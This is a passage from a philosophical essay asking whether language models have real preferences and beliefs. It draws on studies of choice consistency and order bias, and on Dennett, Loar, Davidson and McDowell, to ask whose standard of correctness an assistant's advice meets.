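The larger models' choices fitted this pattern better than the smaller models' did. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences. Coin tosses would produce them in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight ways of settling three comparisons are circular. By this standard, the models did far better than Davidson and Suppes's music students.

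Other studies have found less consistency. In 2023 Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge which of two answers to a question was better. They could make it favour a smaller model, Vicuna-13B, over ChatGPT itself on 66 of 80 questions just by changing the order of the answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the values models expressed depended heavily on how the researchers presented the questions.

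Both findings can be right. If a model always picks the outcome listed first, and researchers ask every question in both orders and average the answers, the model will look indifferent even though each answer followed a rigid rule. Averages can form a tidy pattern while single choices depend on something irrelevant. Davidson and Marschak allowed for some variation in people's choices, but their theory assumed that it came from chance rather than from the order of the outcomes.

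Even a model whose answers are perfectly consistent may not want anything, since it might have learned from human writing which outcomes people tend to prefer. Consistency here plays the same part as Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion, and the evidence for a real preference would be stronger if the model also met something like their use criterion. For example, a model that ranks clean rivers above new roads in a questionnaire should show some sign of that ranking when a user asks it to help plan a town.

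### Whose standard is it?

Suppose a language-model assistant on Ana's phone reads the forecast, recommends an umbrella, and changes its advice when the forecast changes. Dennett would say that the assistant believes it will rain, provided that attributing this belief helps us predict what the assistant does. Interpretivists who look for the interpretation that makes the best overall sense of its behaviour will probably agree, unless its answers to further questions are incoherent.

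A functionalist such as Loar needs to know how the assistant works inside. He could attribute the belief to an assistant built like Ruth and withhold it from one built like Sally, even if both always gave the same advice. He would treat probes and thought logs as direct evidence about beliefs, while for Dennett they matter only if they improve our predictions.

It is least clear whether the assistant meets the requirement that thinkers have a language. It produces far more language than any chimpanzee, but Davidson required a thinker to mean something by its words, and whether the assistant does depends on its history with rain and with other speakers. McDowell would ask whether it can consider if the forecast is a good reason to expect rain. It can print a paragraph about how reliable forecasts are, but its fluency can't settle whether that paragraph expresses a thought, which is the point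 in dispute.

The three views also differ over when the assistant has made a mistake. If it prints "It is raining" on a dry day, Ana has reason to complain, but not if she asked for a story about a storm. In both cases the standard is hers, just as the standard that a calculator should add correctly seems to come from its makers. The coin-seeking agent failed by its designers' standard when it ran past the coin and carried on, but nothing about its behaviour suggests that it had that standard itself.

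A standard is more plausibly the system's own if it helps explain how the system corrects itself. If the assistant checks its weather advice against new evidence even when nobody rewards it or complains, then interpreting it as trying to be right explains more than citing only what its designers wanted. Papineau would add that this still doesn't mean the assistant *ought* to be right.

On McDowell's view, the people who brought Ana up taught her to respond to reasons, and a standard that begins with other people can become one's own. So the assistant's standard could be its own even though its developers trained it to check. McDowell would look for the assistant's ability to ask whether the standard it learned is a good one, as Ana can about hers.
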